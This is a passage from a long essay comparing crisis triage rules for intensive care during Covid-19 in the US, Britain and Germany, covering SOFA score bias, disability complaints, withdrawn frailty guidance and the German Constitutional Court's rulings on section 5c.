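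*Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) analysed 498 patients whom six Boston hospitals had scored under the Massachusetts rules in April and May 2020, while doctors were preparing to use the scores. Twelve of the 79 Black patients, or 15.2 per cent, were in the lowest priority group, compared with 8.1 per cent of all other patients. Because there were so few Black patients, the gap amounts to about six people. The difference between Black and white patients was not statistically significant.

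The researchers also simulated a shortage in which only the highest priority group got ventilators. Of the Black patients on ventilators, 43.9 per cent survived in reality but would have died under this rule, compared with 28.6 per cent of the other patients, according to CIDRAP's *Twice as many Black COVID patients deemed lowest priority in ICU triage*. A simulated lottery led to more deaths overall and did not improve racial equity.

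Results differed at other hospitals. Mills's *Racial Bias in Ventilator Triage Guidelines* summarises a paper in which Black patients had an average SOFA score of 9.2 and white patients 7.5, so triage by SOFA alone gave ventilators to 44 per cent of Black patients and 54 per cent of white patients. In Rochester, by contrast, every rule except the lottery gave Black and Hispanic patients more than their share. Molina and colleagues studied 211 patients in intensive care at a Boston hospital on its busiest day, 18 April 2020. With 50 beds, Hispanic patients did better under all three sets of crisis rules the researchers tested. With 100 beds, they did better only under the revised Massachusetts rules.

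Much of this disagreement comes from differences in who was ill. In Rochester, Black patients on ventilators were 56 years old on average, compared with 64 for white patients, and had slightly lower SOFA scores. At Molina's hospital, Hispanic patients had the fewest chronic illnesses. A rule that favours young people or people without other diseases will help whichever group has more of them in that hospital that month, so no single figure for SOFA's racial bias holds everywhere. The evidence better supports the narrower finding that SOFA tends to overstate Black patients' risk of death, which Hermsen and colleagues found again in both of their groups of hospitals.

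### Complaints about disability and age

Disability groups got several states to change their plans before any hospital had to use them. In March 2020 the Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program and The Arc, a national disability charity, complained to the civil rights office of the federal health department (HHS) about the 2010 ventilator criteria in Alabama's emergency plan. According to the complaint, the criteria allowed hospitals to refuse ventilators to people with "profound mental retardation" or "moderate to severe dementia". They also appeared to allow age cut-offs.

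According to Kempa and Lee (2020), in *HHS-OCR Complaint of Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program*, the civil rights office issued guidance on 28 March that hospitals could not put disabled or older people at the back of the line. The office announced a settlement with Alabama on 8 April. HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020) explains that the state had issued new guidelines in February but left the old criteria on some of its websites, leaving it unclear whether parts of them still applied. Alabama agreed to remove the old criteria, announce that they were not in effect, and keep similar exclusions and age cut-offs out of future plans. The office closed the case without finding the state liable.

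This was a much better appeal than any available at the bedside, because the complainants could challenge the rule itself, the office could press the state to change it for everyone, and no ventilator had to be held back while the complaint was decided. The complainants also caught a failure that no study of SOFA would have found. A hospital using the wrong web page could have turned a patient away before anyone calculated a score.

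HHS's *OCR Resolves Civil Rights Complaint Against Pennsylvania* (2020) announced on 16 April that Pennsylvania had also revised its guidelines after a similar complaint. Tennessee had excluded people with advanced, untreatable neuromuscular disease who needed a long-term ventilator or help with daily living, and it changed its plan by late June. Arizona received federal help with its plan in May 2021. In New York, an advocacy group complained that the state's 2015 guidelines never told hospitals to disregard disability, which left doctors free to assume that a disabled patient would do badly.

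According to Hermsen and colleagues, the complaints also led many states to play down age or drop it from their plans altogether, even as a tie-breaker or one factor among several. The office's director, Roger Severino, had objected to "blunt age cutoffs", under which a hospital would turn away anyone over a certain age without examining them. In the simulations by Jezmir and colleagues, breaking ties by age raised New York's success in picking a survivor from 61 to 71 per cent in groups of five. A state that removed age to avoid discrimination may therefore have adopted a plan that would lead to more deaths.

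Hermsen and colleagues think the states conceded too much. The Age Discrimination Act, which also ended the plan to match kidney donors and patients by age, lets a programme use age to estimate something it needs to know but cannot practically measure. A patient's chance of survival seems to qualify. No court has tested the argument, because the office relied on informal guidance and quick settlements.

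There is still a case for caution about scoring patients by age. In the Rochester simulation, putting younger patients first shifted survival heavily towards the young, and a sick 45-year-old would nearly always have had priority over a healthy 75-year-old. A formula that combines age with other facts is less crude, but with a weight of 2.6 points per decade it would often rank patients in the same order.

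### Proposed corrections

The most direct correction would be a higher SOFA limit for Black patients, which Miller and colleagues used in their calculation. Hermsen and colleagues reject using race in a triage score for practical, political and legal reasons, because it would openly rank one patient above another by race. They would rather rebuild the score so that it no longer treats long-standing kidney disease as a new organ failure. Removing the double count of kidney disease is not enough, since Jezmir and colleagues tried this with Colorado's rule and its predictions for patients with kidney disease hardly improved.

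Adding age to SOFA slightly reduces its overestimate of Black patients' mortality, since Black patients tend to become critically ill younger. At the St Louis hospitals, 12.0 per cent of Black patients' periods on life support ended in death, while SOFA alone had predicted 13.6 per cent and SOFA with age 13.4 per cent.

Miller and colleagues also discuss reserving some ventilators for patients from disadvantaged areas and ranking patients separately within each group. This addresses the possibility that poor and Black communities may have more people who need intensive care, which even a perfect score would not correct. But someone would have to decide how many ventilators to reserve, and the hospital would still need a way to rank patients within each group. Using SOFA to do so would bring back most of the old errors.

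Another proposal is to break ties with an index of neighbourhood disadvantage, as a national committee recommended for Covid vaccines. Under New York's tiers, the index would often have decided who got the ventilator, because almost every group of five ended in a tie.

In a commentary on the Boston study, Hayley Gershengorn warned against abandoning crisis standards, because hospitals might fall back on first come, first served or favour people with money and connections. She wanted professional organisations to write one national guideline that communities could adapt. She argued that patients could hardly trust a decision if a nearby hospital would have made a different one.

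States have changed their scoring formulas less than their exclusion criteria. Massachusetts dropped its list of chronic illnesses, and other states removed age or disability criteria. But in May 2025 Hermsen and colleagues still described SOFA as the cornerstone of most state protocols. They knew of no state that had adopted a more complex statistical model for rationing life support, and doubted that public health agencies would adopt one soon, partly because such models are hard to explain.

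### What happened at the bedside

Most hospitals never used the scores to ration ventilators. The Boston hospitals scored their patients in advance, then found enough extra beds and machines to treat them all. None of the 22 Midwestern hospitals activated crisis standards or ran out of ventilators. Researchers have documented only one case of ventilator rationing under New York's exclusion criteria during New York City's first surge. In 2021 Idaho and Alaska did activate standards that explicitly allowed hospitals to ration ventilators.

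Even in Idaho, activation did not necessarily put a triage officer in charge. For *Experiences of US Clinicians Contending With Health Care Resource Scarcity*, Butler, Wightman and colleagues (2023) interviewed 23 clinicians in four states between December 2020 and December 2021, including four clinicians in Idaho. "We never activated our triage committee," one Idaho clinician said. Beds went to whoever came first or happened to phone when one became free. Another clinician had helped write guidelines meant to spread the distress of these decisions among several people, but ended up rationing care alone.

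Doctors often had to ration resources other than ventilators, such as dialysis and hospital beds. A Minnesota doctor with two patients waiting for one place in a long-term hospital chose the one aged about 50 over the 80-year-old. A Californian doctor became quicker to refuse continuous dialysis to patients who seemed unlikely to benefit, because trying it for a day might delay someone else's treatment. An Idaho clinician asked a transfer centre to find room for a patient in a rural hospital who needed dialysis, and offered to treat the patient in a corridor. A supervisor refused the request two hours later.

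SOFA would not have settled all of these cases. No tier took into account a patient's distance from the receiving hospital. Another Idaho clinician explained that a less sick patient in a small hospital four hours away could be in more danger than a sicker one who had already arrived.

In the first year of the pandemic, 61 clinicians interviewed for Butler, Wong and colleagues' *US Clinicians' Experiences and Perspectives on Resource Limitation and Patient Care* (2020) described similar problems. They said their institutions had planned a systematic way to allocate resources, but the plans did not cover many of the difficulties they met. Neither set of interviews can show how common informal rationing was. The later group was small, and the researchers found some of its members through colleagues' recommendations.

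The interviews suggest why the written plans had so little effect. The plans were written for a clear moment when the ventilators would run out and someone would declare a crisis. In practice, nurses, beds and dialysis machines became scarce gradually and at different times. At one Idaho hospital, the intensive-care doctors thought the state should declare a crisis, but the administrators did not think the hospital was in one. The University of California's plan also left the declaration to regional authorities or a hospital administrator and barred individual clinicians from making it. This rule prevents each doctor from rationing by their own standards, but only if the officials act in time.

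When they did not, the doctor at the bedside had to choose without the protections in the plans. There was no separate triage officer, no review within 30 minutes and often no written reason. One Idaho clinician doubted that the crisis standards would help much in a lawsuit and did not want to test them in court. The Minnesota doctor's choice between a 50-year-old and an 80-year-old resembled the Seattle committee's choices, except that one person made it with little time to think.

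These choices also left very little to learn from. The University of California's plan required hospitals to track deaths during triage by race, sex and income, and to publish a report when the emergency ended. Both duties applied only to formal triage, so a hospital that rationed informally would have had no duty under such a plan to count the patients who went without.

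## Britain's withdrawn guidance on intensive care in 2020

The United Kingdom never had an official rule for rationing intensive care. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, some doctors suggested ranking patients by SOFA score, as many American states later planned to do, but the idea did not catch on. By March 2020 the danger looked much greater. Government modellers estimated that the NHS might need 59,000 ventilators, but hospitals could find only 7,357, including some made for ambulances. These figures come from an expert report for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) by the intensive-care doctors Charlotte Summers and Ganesh Suntharalingam.

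Two attempts at guidance followed within days. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for the NHS, published guidance that relied on a measure of frailty. The health department commissioned a points score, then decided not to issue it.

### A scale designed for older people

The Clinical Frailty Scale has nine grades, from 1 (very fit) to 9 (terminally ill). The Canadian doctor Kenneth Rockwood and his colleagues developed it for elderly people. Staff choose a grade by asking how active the patient was two weeks before coming to hospital, and how much help they needed. Someone at grade 3 has their illnesses under control but does little exercise beyond walking. Someone at grade 5 needs help with shopping and heavy housework, and someone at grade 7 depends on others for all personal care. Staff use these everyday abilities to estimate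 the body's capacity to recover, which doctors cannot measure directly.

On 20 March 2020 NICE told hospitals, in its *COVID-19 rapid guideline* (2020), to assess every adult for frailty on admission, regardless of age or Covid status. Under the original flowchart, which appears in University Hospitals of North Midlands' *COVID-19 rapid guideline* (2021), patients below frailty grade 5 were candidates for critical care if they wanted it. For patients at grade 5 or above, doctors had to consider whether critical care was appropriate.

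NICE said the guideline aimed to keep patients safe and make the best use of NHS resources. Goodwin, Shelton and Weiner argue in *Frailty and the value of a human in Covid times* that the second aim made frailty an implicit way of rationing care. Unlike the American crisis standards, the guideline applied from the first day, even in a hospital with empty beds.

The scale would put a healthy 30-year-old with a learning disability who needs someone else to wash and dress her at grade 7, the same as a very frail 85-year-old. Irene Tuffrey-Wijne, a nurse and professor of intellectual disability, told the nursing publisher RCNi that needing help with daily living does not mean a person cannot recover from a virus. The Down's syndrome charity DSRF UK said that, to its knowledge, nobody had validated the scale for adults with learning disabilities. The National Autistic Society emailed NICE on 23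 March, in correspondence since published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). Lawyers for people with learning disabilities also gave notice of a legal challenge.

NICE changed the text on 25 March, according to its log of amendments (NICE, 2020). Doctors were no longer to use the scale for younger people, or for anyone with a stable long-term disability, a learning disability or autism. The new flowchart limited the scale to patients over 65. The law firm Hempsons reproduced the flowchart in its briefing *Coronavirus and Critical Care* (2020).

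NICE acted on complaints about its guideline in five days, while NHSBT took years to act on those about its liver score. It helped that the guideline was public and the mistake could be explained without statistics. But the people NICE excluded from the scale now depended on a doctor's individual assessment. A doctor who thought a disabled person's life was worth less could still act on that belief, and the family would have no score to dispute.

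### Points for age, frailty and illness

On 21 March the Department of Health and Social Care asked three people to work out how hospitals should choose between patients if intensive-care beds ran out. Jonathan Montgomery, a professor of healthcare law, chaired the group. The other members were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a professor of general practice, and Suntharalingam. They reported to the chief medical officers of the four nations and to Stephen Powis, NHS England's medical director.

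Their plan used CRITCON, a scale from 0 to 4 on which intensive-care staff report the strain on their unit. Hospitals could start ranking patients only at level 4, after a national declaration and after they had transferred patients between them until no accessible bed remained. The group's brief left out two harder questions: whether to turn patients away to keep beds free, and whether to take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another, as the University of California's plan allowed.

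Lung and intensive-care doctors drew up a one-page sheet for ranking patients. *COVID-19 Decision Support Tool* (2024), from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, is an early draft of it. Points for age rise from 0 for patients under 50 to 6 for those over 80. The patient's frailty grade, from 1 to 9, is added to the score. Most of the listed illnesses add one point, and a cardiac arrest in the last three years adds two. The table scores a hypothetical 72-year-old man who walks every day but does no other exercise.

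| | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 71 to 75 | 4 |
| Frailty grade 3 | 3 |
| High blood pressure | 1 |
| Diabetes that needs medication | 1 |
| **Total** | **9** |

Anyone who scored above 8 points was to be treated on a ward. The man might have had a trial of CPAP, a mask that pushes air into the lungs. If that failed, he would have had oxygen through an ordinary face mask, and then palliative care. Without diabetes and high blood pressure, he would have scored 7 and been given a place in intensive care. Under NICE's guideline, he counted as less frail with or without those conditions.

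Some of the weights are hard to defend. High blood pressure adds as many points as active cancer. A very fit 85-year-old with no illnesses also gets 7 points, so the sheet was not a simple age limit, but it would have ranked that patient ahead of the man of 72. It left room for clinical discretion and called for "special consideration" where a stable condition distorted the frailty grade.

The more serious problem was that the limit to a national emergency appeared only in the surrounding plan, not on the sheet itself. A doctor who saw only the sheet would have found a cut-off of 8 with a treatment beside it, and nothing to show that the cut-off was meant for use only when every intensive care bed in the country was full.

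The group consulted age and disability organisations and the department's ethics advisers, and replaced the points with written descriptions. It also dropped the scale's drawings of stooped and bedbound figures, which could seem demeaning. On 28 March the department told Montgomery that it no longer expected beds to run out and would issue no guidance. NHSBT had suspended named liver offers the day before, so doctors were again deciding who received livers as well as who received intensive care.

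Powis later gave the Inquiry further reasons. According to The i, he had been "terrified" that the NHS would be overwhelmed, but came to fear that staff would use the tool unnecessarily. He also thought it would be controversial, and nobody had discussed it widely with patients or the public.

By then the draft had already circulated in the professional networks, and an unknown member of one of them had leaked an early version, including the points, to the press. More than one version may have existed, since The i describes a point deducted for women, which is not on the sheet above. In April the Intensive Care Society, a professional body, published the finished framework, which the government had not adopted, to correct the impression left by the leak. The Royal College of Physicians endorsed it. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors, and the British Medical Association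 (BMA) declined to, although the BMA had been calling on the government to publish much the same thing. Doctors could therefore find both this framework and the leaked score, which its drafters had abandoned.

### Ordinary judgement, ordinary law

Official policy throughout the pandemic was that the usual rules for intensive care still applied. Doctors were to admit patients who had a reversible illness, were strong enough to survive the treatment and wanted it, and to send them to another hospital if their own unit was full. The GMC, the BMA and the Royal College of Physicians issued statements of principle, and some hospitals set up ethics groups to advise on difficult cases. None of the national statements explained how to choose between two patients who both met the usual criteria.

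Doctors also lacked the special legal protection that New York gave its health workers. Hempsons told hospitals to seek advice before withdrawing treatment against the clear wishes of a patient or family, as they would in any other year. Summers and Suntharalingam report that staff at all levels felt exposed. In IFF Research's *Escalation of care survey findings* (2024), produced for the Inquiry, health workers asked for clear, consistent guidance and for managers who would shield them from unfair criticism. Four in five said they had acted against their values during the pandemic, though that figure covers much more than rationing.

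### Were patients refused intensive care?

Hospitals in England added intensive-care beds during the pandemic and staffed them by giving each specialist nurse more patients. By the official count, beds never ran out. On 23 January 2021, at the height of the second wave, patients occupied 5,509 of 6,305 intensive-care beds, whereas England had only 3,654 such beds a year earlier. One specialist nurse normally looks after one ventilated patient, but national guidance at the time allowed one for every six. Hospitals also moved 2,152 critically ill patients elsewhere for lack of space between December 2020 and February 2021, compared with 68 in the same months a year before.

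Summers and Suntharalingam think some units were probably overwhelmed at times and that doctors there, consciously or not, became stricter about whom they admitted. They cite a study of 142,540 patients, most of them in the UK, hospitalised with Covid between March and December 2020. Patients were less likely to reach intensive care in April and October than in June and August, and the difference was greater for the elderly. Deaths on ordinary wards were highest when older patients were least likely to be admitted to intensive care. Better treatment may account for some of the improvement after April, but it cannot explain why admission became less likely again in October.

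A second study found that intensive-care patients during the first peak were slightly younger than those before or after it, and less likely to have needed help with daily life. The study suggested that this might reflect rationing, or the treatment of less severe cases elsewhere. There is some support for the second explanation, because many wards began giving CPAP, and in some hospitals perhaps half of the patients on that level of support were outside intensive care, where national statistics did not count them.

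"There was clearly overwhelm," said Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, when she published her report on healthcare systems in March 2026. She added that hospitals had been unable to admit some patients, particularly to intensive care, according to The Irish Times' *UK’s NHS ‘teetered on brink of collapse’ during Covid pandemic, inquiry finds* (2026). Ministers, including the former health secretary Matt Hancock, had refused to call the NHS overwhelmed because they took the word to mean total collapse. The Inquiry's *We coped, but only just* (2026) concludes that many Covid patients did not get the care they would normally have received.

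I think the evidence for informal rationing is strong, but it can't show how many people died as a result. Most families couldn't find out whether rationing had affected their own relative. If a doctor kept a patient on a ward, the notes might record a "ward-based ceiling of care", and the family could not tell whether the doctor thought intensive care would fail or had no bed to offer.

### Do-not-resuscitate decisions

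A do-not-resuscitate notice is an instruction not to attempt CPR if a patient's heart stops. It is not supposed to affect any other treatment, but studies before the pandemic found that it sometimes did. A notice written for the wrong reasons could therefore also keep a patient out of intensive care.

The Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care in England, investigated at the government's request. In November 2020 it reported "unacceptable and inappropriate" notices at the start of the pandemic, mainly in care homes and other community services. In its final report in 2021, families and carers described blanket decisions covering whole groups of people, but the organisations the regulator asked did not recognise the practice. The regulator also found that staff had made many decisions properly and with compassion.

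No national body approved making resuscitation decisions for whole groups of patients. NHS England (2020) reminded hospitals that spring that a learning disability was never a reason for a do-not-resuscitate notice, repeating Powis's earlier statement that "learning disabilities are not fatal conditions". *No Protective Ring Around the Care Homes* (The System on Trial, 2026) reports that the Inquiry returned to the subject in its October 2026 report on care homes, which called resuscitation decisions based on age or disability unacceptable.

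A blanket notice is a very crude allocation rule. A manager or doctor applies it to everyone in a category, but nobody publishes it, and the organisation can later deny that it existed.

### Would a national rule have been better?

Summers and Suntharalingam believe that openness is the best safeguard. They think exhausted staff without guidance are more likely to start rationing too early and by inconsistent standards. Suntharalingam was defending his own work, but some disability advocates had reached a similar conclusion. They went to court, unsuccessfully, because they feared that the lack of published guidance would itself lead to unfair treatment.

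The public might also have been more prepared for the discussion than officials assumed. In the summer of 2020, researchers gave 763 people selected to represent the UK population a set of hypothetical choices. Their answers suggested broad support for saving as much life as possible, even if that meant taking age and frailty into account.

The argument against a national rule is that it would have repeated the same errors in every hospital. In March 2020, doctors knew little about who was likely to survive Covid. The draft added up to 6 points for age, and further points for other illnesses, to a patient's frailty grade. A study of ten hospitals in Italy and the UK that spring, described in the University of Oxford's *Rationing by frailty*, found that frailty predicted death better than age or other illnesses did. But frail patients may have died more often partly because doctors were less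 willing to send them to intensive care. The British Geriatrics Society's *COVID-19*, a review of this research, describes frailty as a useful predictor but says nobody knows how doctors applied it in practice.

Many bereaved families think the draft did harm even though it was never issued. Nicola Brook, a solicitor who represents more than 7,000 of them, told The i that the thinking behind it had been shared and that elderly and disabled people were "written off" as a result. If she is right, withholding the tool failed to protect those people and kept anyone from getting it corrected, as the charities had done with NICE's guideline.

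The government was right not to issue the points, but the rest of the plan did not depend on data about Covid. Ministers could have published the rule that no hospital may rank patients while another has a bed, and said who could declare that the beds had run out. I'm not sure how much this would have changed doctors' decisions, since official policy already told them to transfer patients and some probably rationed anyway. Nobody ever made the declaration, so the ranking would not have been used. Still, a family could have asked whether a refusal had broken the rule, and the hospital would have had to answer.

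Powis told the Inquiry that nobody should try to write such a tool in the middle of a pandemic again, and that society should settle the matter in normal times. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems*, Hallett recommended a UK-wide framework, developed with the public, that sets out when it applies and doctors' legal duties under it. Governments would have to publicly evaluate any use of it. She asked for a plan and a timetable within six months. The Department of Health and Social Care's *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 3 report* (2026) came out on 14 September, five days before that deadline.

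## Germany's triage law and the court that struck it down

Disability advocates in Britain lost their case over the lack of a published rule for rationing intensive care. A similar complaint succeeded in Germany, where the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in December 2021 that lawmakers had to act. Parliament passed a triage law a year later, and in 2025 the same court declared it void.

### The doctors' recommendations

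On 25 March 2020 the German association for intensive-care and emergency medicine (DIVI) published recommendations for choosing between patients if beds ran out. It had consulted seven other professional societies. Doctors were to compare patients' prospects, which DIVI defined as the likelihood of surviving the acute illness with intensive care. Frailty and serious additional illnesses counted as signs of poor prospects.

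Nine people brought a constitutional complaint that year, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's order, *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021). The court found the complaint admissible for eight of them. The eight had physical impairments and relied on others for help, often at close quarters, which made them more likely to catch the virus. They feared that doctors would treat their impairments as additional illnesses or as frailty, and therefore give them low priority. They also argued that people affected by a triage rule could influence it only if parliament wrote it.

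In July 2020 the judges refused to issue an emergency order because they saw no specific risk at the time that hospitals would run out of beds. They decided the case itself 17 months later.

### Why professional guidance was not enough

Germany's constitution forbids disadvantaging anyone because of a disability. The Court held that this also obliges the state to protect disabled people from discrimination by others, such as hospital staff. Lawmakers usually have wide discretion over how to do that, and the Court intervenes only if they have taken no measures or plainly inadequate ones. Lawmakers had done nothing about the allocation of intensive-care beds, even though patients' lives were at risk and a patient who needs a ventilator can do little to protect themselves from a doctor's prejudice.

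The judges did not object to DIVI's main criterion, the likelihood of surviving the present illness, because in their view it does not put a value on anyone's life. They objected to ranking patients by long-term survival, because people whose disability shortens their life, or whose doctor wrongly assumes that it does, would regularly lose out. Massachusetts had switched to life expectancy in April 2020 to make its triage fairer.

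The recommendations did not make clear enough that an additional illness mattered only if it made the patient less likely to survive the current one. In an April 2020 press release, DIVI itself had called illnesses that shorten life expectancy a significant factor, and it corrected this in July. The recommendations also left frailty undefined and referred to a frailty scale designed for other purposes, which posed the same risk to disabled people as NICE's first guideline.

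DIVI's latest draft recommendations, from November 2021, explicitly ruled out prioritising patients on the basis of disability. But the recommendations were not legally binding, and the medical bodies' own evidence suggested that doctors might not follow them. DIVI warned the Court that hospitals would often make these decisions ad hoc, without clear criteria, and had called the legal uncertainty an "unbearable" burden on doctors. The German Medical Association conceded that "subjective elements" could enter the decision. Other expert groups said that medical staff often misjudge how disabled people live. The judges also found the doctors' oath, which forbids discrimination, too vague to protect anyone.

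The Federal Constitutional Court ordered lawmakers to act as soon as possible but did not prescribe a specific rule. They could set criteria, require several people to decide, insist on written records or improve staff training. They had to leave the final medical judgement to the treating doctors and avoid procedures so slow that other patients would die.

### Section 5c, step by step

Parliament responded by adding section 5c to the Infection Protection Act in December 2022. *Germany* (2025), a Library of Congress legal report, sets out the main provisions.

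The section applied only when a communicable disease had at least partly caused a shortage of life-sustaining intensive care. A shortage after an earthquake would not have counted. Once the section applied, it covered every patient who needed a bed, including those without the disease.

Two doctors with at least two years of intensive care experience then had to examine the patients independently and agree on who should get the bed. If they disagreed, a third specialist joined them and the majority decided, according to Alpmann Schmidt's *Triage-Regelungen verfassungswidrig* (2026), a law tutor's analysis of the later judgment. American plans had given this choice to a triage officer. A second independent examination works well for catching careless mistakes, but less well against a stereotype that both doctors share.

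The law allowed doctors to consider only each patient's current and short-term probability of survival, and required them to disregard disability, age and frailty. It was stricter than the American and British plans that gave points for age or chronic illness.

The law also banned ex-post triage, which means taking a bed or ventilator away from one patient to treat another with a better chance of survival. Further paragraphs dealt with documentation, supervision and notification, so that there would be a written record to check.

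### When the first patient keeps the bed

The ban on withdrawal could make the order of arrival matter more than the chance of survival. Suppose a hospital has one intensive care bed left. Patient A has a 30 per cent chance of surviving with it and patient B has an 80 per cent chance. Each will die without it.

| Order of arrival | Under section 5c | If doctors may withdraw treatment |
|---|---|---|
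| Both at the same time | B gets the bed | B gets the bed |
| B on Monday, A on Tuesday | B keeps the bed | B keeps the bed |
| A on Monday, B on Tuesday | A keeps the bed | B takes over the bed |

Only the last row differs. Under section 5c, A keeps the bed because A came first, so the bed has a 30 per cent chance of saving a life instead of 80 per cent. The survival criterion applied only between patients who were waiting at the same time. A full hospital therefore had to wait for a bed to become free and then compare the patients who were still alive and needed it.

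The doctors argue that more patients die under the ban, and that it makes them watch a patient die whom they could probably have saved. It could also discourage them from giving a weak patient a trial of treatment. A doctor who expects stronger patients tomorrow, and knows they can't take the bed back, has a reason to decide that today's patient doesn't need the bed.

The first argument for the ban is that on Tuesday B is asking for help, while A is asking only that nobody stop treatment already under way. If doctors could withdraw that treatment, every patient in intensive care would risk losing their place for as long as the shortage lasted. Someone who recovered slowly, perhaps because of a disability, might keep their place through several comparisons and then lose it in the next.

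The American studies of SOFA also suggest that a doctor's estimates would be far less reliable than the percentages in the example. When two estimates are close, taking a ventilator away means ending a treatment that may be working because of a difference that may not exist. I find the ban convincing in those cases, but much less so when the estimates are 30 and 80 percent. Section 5c treated both situations the same way.

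Arrival order is not neutral either. It probably favours people who live near a hospital or have a relative who would notice them getting worse and call an ambulance.

### Objections from both sides

Fourteen doctors challenged the law with the support of the Marburger Bund, a doctors' union. Two of them were emergency and intensive-care doctors from Bremerhaven, according to Ärztekammer Bremen's *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025). The doctors argued that parliament was interfering with their freedom to practise their profession and choose treatments.

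Some doctors rejected any law on triage. *Besser spät als nie* (2025), an editorial in the Hesse medical journal *Hessisches Ärzteblatt*, said that triage could never be regulated by statute, since each case needs a medical assessment guided by ethics and humanity. But section 5c left that assessment to doctors. It took away only their choice of which facts count, which is partly a moral question, as the abstinence rule for liver patients had shown.

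Disability groups wanted to keep the ban on withdrawal but thought the survival criterion still left room for discrimination. In April 2026, the Deutscher Behindertenrat, an alliance of disability organisations, set out its position in the *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*. It accepted that doctors should ask whether a patient has a real chance of surviving intensive care, but argued that if several patients do, doctors should not compare their chances.

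Suppose one patient uses a wheelchair and has a muscle disease that weakens her breathing. Her chance of survival is 55 per cent, and another patient's is 65 per cent. Under section 5c, the second patient would get the bed. Even if both estimates were accurate, the first patient would be denied the bed because of the effects of her disability. If a doctor had unconsciously lowered her estimate by ten points because of the wheelchair, she would be denied it because of bias, which is worse, and the written record would look the same. Under the alliance's proposal, both patients would qualify and neither would rank higher.

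The hospital would still have only one bed, and the alliance did not say how to choose who gets it. The obvious methods would be a lottery or order of arrival. Either would treat the two patients above fairly, but it would also give the patient with a 30 per cent chance the same claim as the one with an 80 per cent chance, unless 30 per cent fell below the threshold for a real chance. Somebody would have to set that threshold. The Constitutional Court had accepted the survival criterion in 2021, so the alliance was asking lawmakers to go further than the judges thought the constitution required.

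The alliance also asked for trained patient representatives in hospitals to ensure that doctors applied only the permitted criterion. It wanted nurses and doctors from outside the treating team to take part in decisions, and hospitals to send patients to other states or abroad before anyone considered triage.

### The wrong legislature

The Court decided the doctors' case on 23 September 2025 and published its decision on 4 November. It declared section 5c void on grounds that had little to do with how to choose between patients.

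In Germany, the states make the law on any subject that the constitution does not assign to the federation. The federation may pass "measures against" communicable diseases, and the judges held that such measures must aim to contain or prevent a disease, as vaccination and food hygiene rules do. Section 5c instead governed how doctors allocated beds after a disease had caused a shortage, and it made nobody less likely to become infected. It also applied to patients who did not have the disease. This was fair, since someone with a heart attack may need the same bed as someone with Covid, but it made the section look even less like infection control.

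The judges rejected several other federal powers as a basis for the law, according to passages quoted by Alpmann Schmidt. The power over public welfare was too general, because the constitution deals with health in separate, narrower clauses. The power over private law did not fit, because section 5c also covered unconscious patients, who could not agree to a contract with the hospital. The judges also said the federation can claim an unwritten power only where a national rule is more than convenient. Although the spread of a virus across state borders is a good practical argument for such a rule, they saw no reason why the states could not regulate triage themselves.

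Doctors' constitutional right to professional freedom lets them treat patients according to medical standards, without outside instructions on whether or how to treat them. Section 5c restricted that right. Lawmakers may restrict it for good reasons, but only if they have the power to legislate on the subject. The federal parliament lacked that power, so the restriction was unconstitutional, and the judges never had to decide whether protecting disabled patients was a good enough reason. A state law with the same wording might be upheld.

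The doctors had also claimed that the law violated their freedom of conscience. The judges rejected this claim, the Library of Congress reports, because the doctors had described their work in general rather than particular decisions that the law would force on them. Two of the eight judges dissented from the decision to void the law.

The most disputed question, the withdrawal of treatment, remains open. The judges did not examine it in 2021, and in 2025 they neither ruled on whether a legislature may forbid it nor gave doctors permission to do it. A doctor who disconnects one patient to treat another knows which patient will die, unlike the Göttingen surgeon. Heuking's *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025), a law firm's briefing, warns of consequences for doctors' criminal liability.

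### Sixteen states and one duty

The 2021 order still stands, so lawmakers still have to protect disabled patients. Verfassungsblog's *Schutzpflicht mit 16 Adressaten* ("a duty to protect with 16 addressees", 2025) accuses the Court of telling "the legislator" that it had violated its duty, then announcing four years later that the federal parliament was not the legislator. The complaint is fair, because parliament had done roughly what the judges suggested and disabled people ended up with no statutory protection.

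The federal parliament may have another option. The judges mentioned that it could regulate the contracts between doctors and patients and build protection into the general law on equal treatment. But according to the Library of Congress, parliament explicitly decided against this when it drafted section 5c. A rule based on contracts would also have to deal with patients who arrive unconscious.

Otherwise, each of the 16 states has to legislate. The day after the ruling, the disability alliance Deutscher Behindertenrat said in *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zu Triage-Regelungen ist ein fatales Signal* (2025) that people feared their protection would depend on where they lived. This could easily happen in Bremerhaven, where the two doctors work. The city belongs to the state of Bremen but is surrounded by Lower Saxony, so an ambulance driver's choice of hospital could determine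 which triage law applied to a patient. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state disability commissioners called on the states to agree on uniform rules immediately.

State politicians have mostly said they want the same thing. In December 2025 the Berlin government answered *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt* (Wahlen, 2025), a written question from a Green member of the city's parliament. The government accepted that the states were now responsible, said that all 16 needed the same rules, and promised to involve the groups at risk of discrimination, but it gave no timetable. Wahlen had also asked which guidelines would apply if Berlin's hospitals had to ration intensive care before new rules were in place. The government named none and replied that no such situation existed at the time. In a state without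 its own law, doctors would presumably turn again to professional recommendations, which the Court had found inadequate in 2021.

In January 2026, the Christian Democrats in Bremen called for reliable, non-discriminatory triage rules for the state in a motion, CDU-Fraktion in der Bremischen Bürgerschaft's *Menschenwürde garantieren* (2026). The health ministers of all the states met in Hanover on 10 and 11 June, four and a half years after the Court had asked for a law as soon as possible. Their agenda included a uniform approach to triage rules, according to the Gesundheitsministerkonferenz's *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift* (2026).

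## AI models proposed for allocation and the legal duties of human oversight

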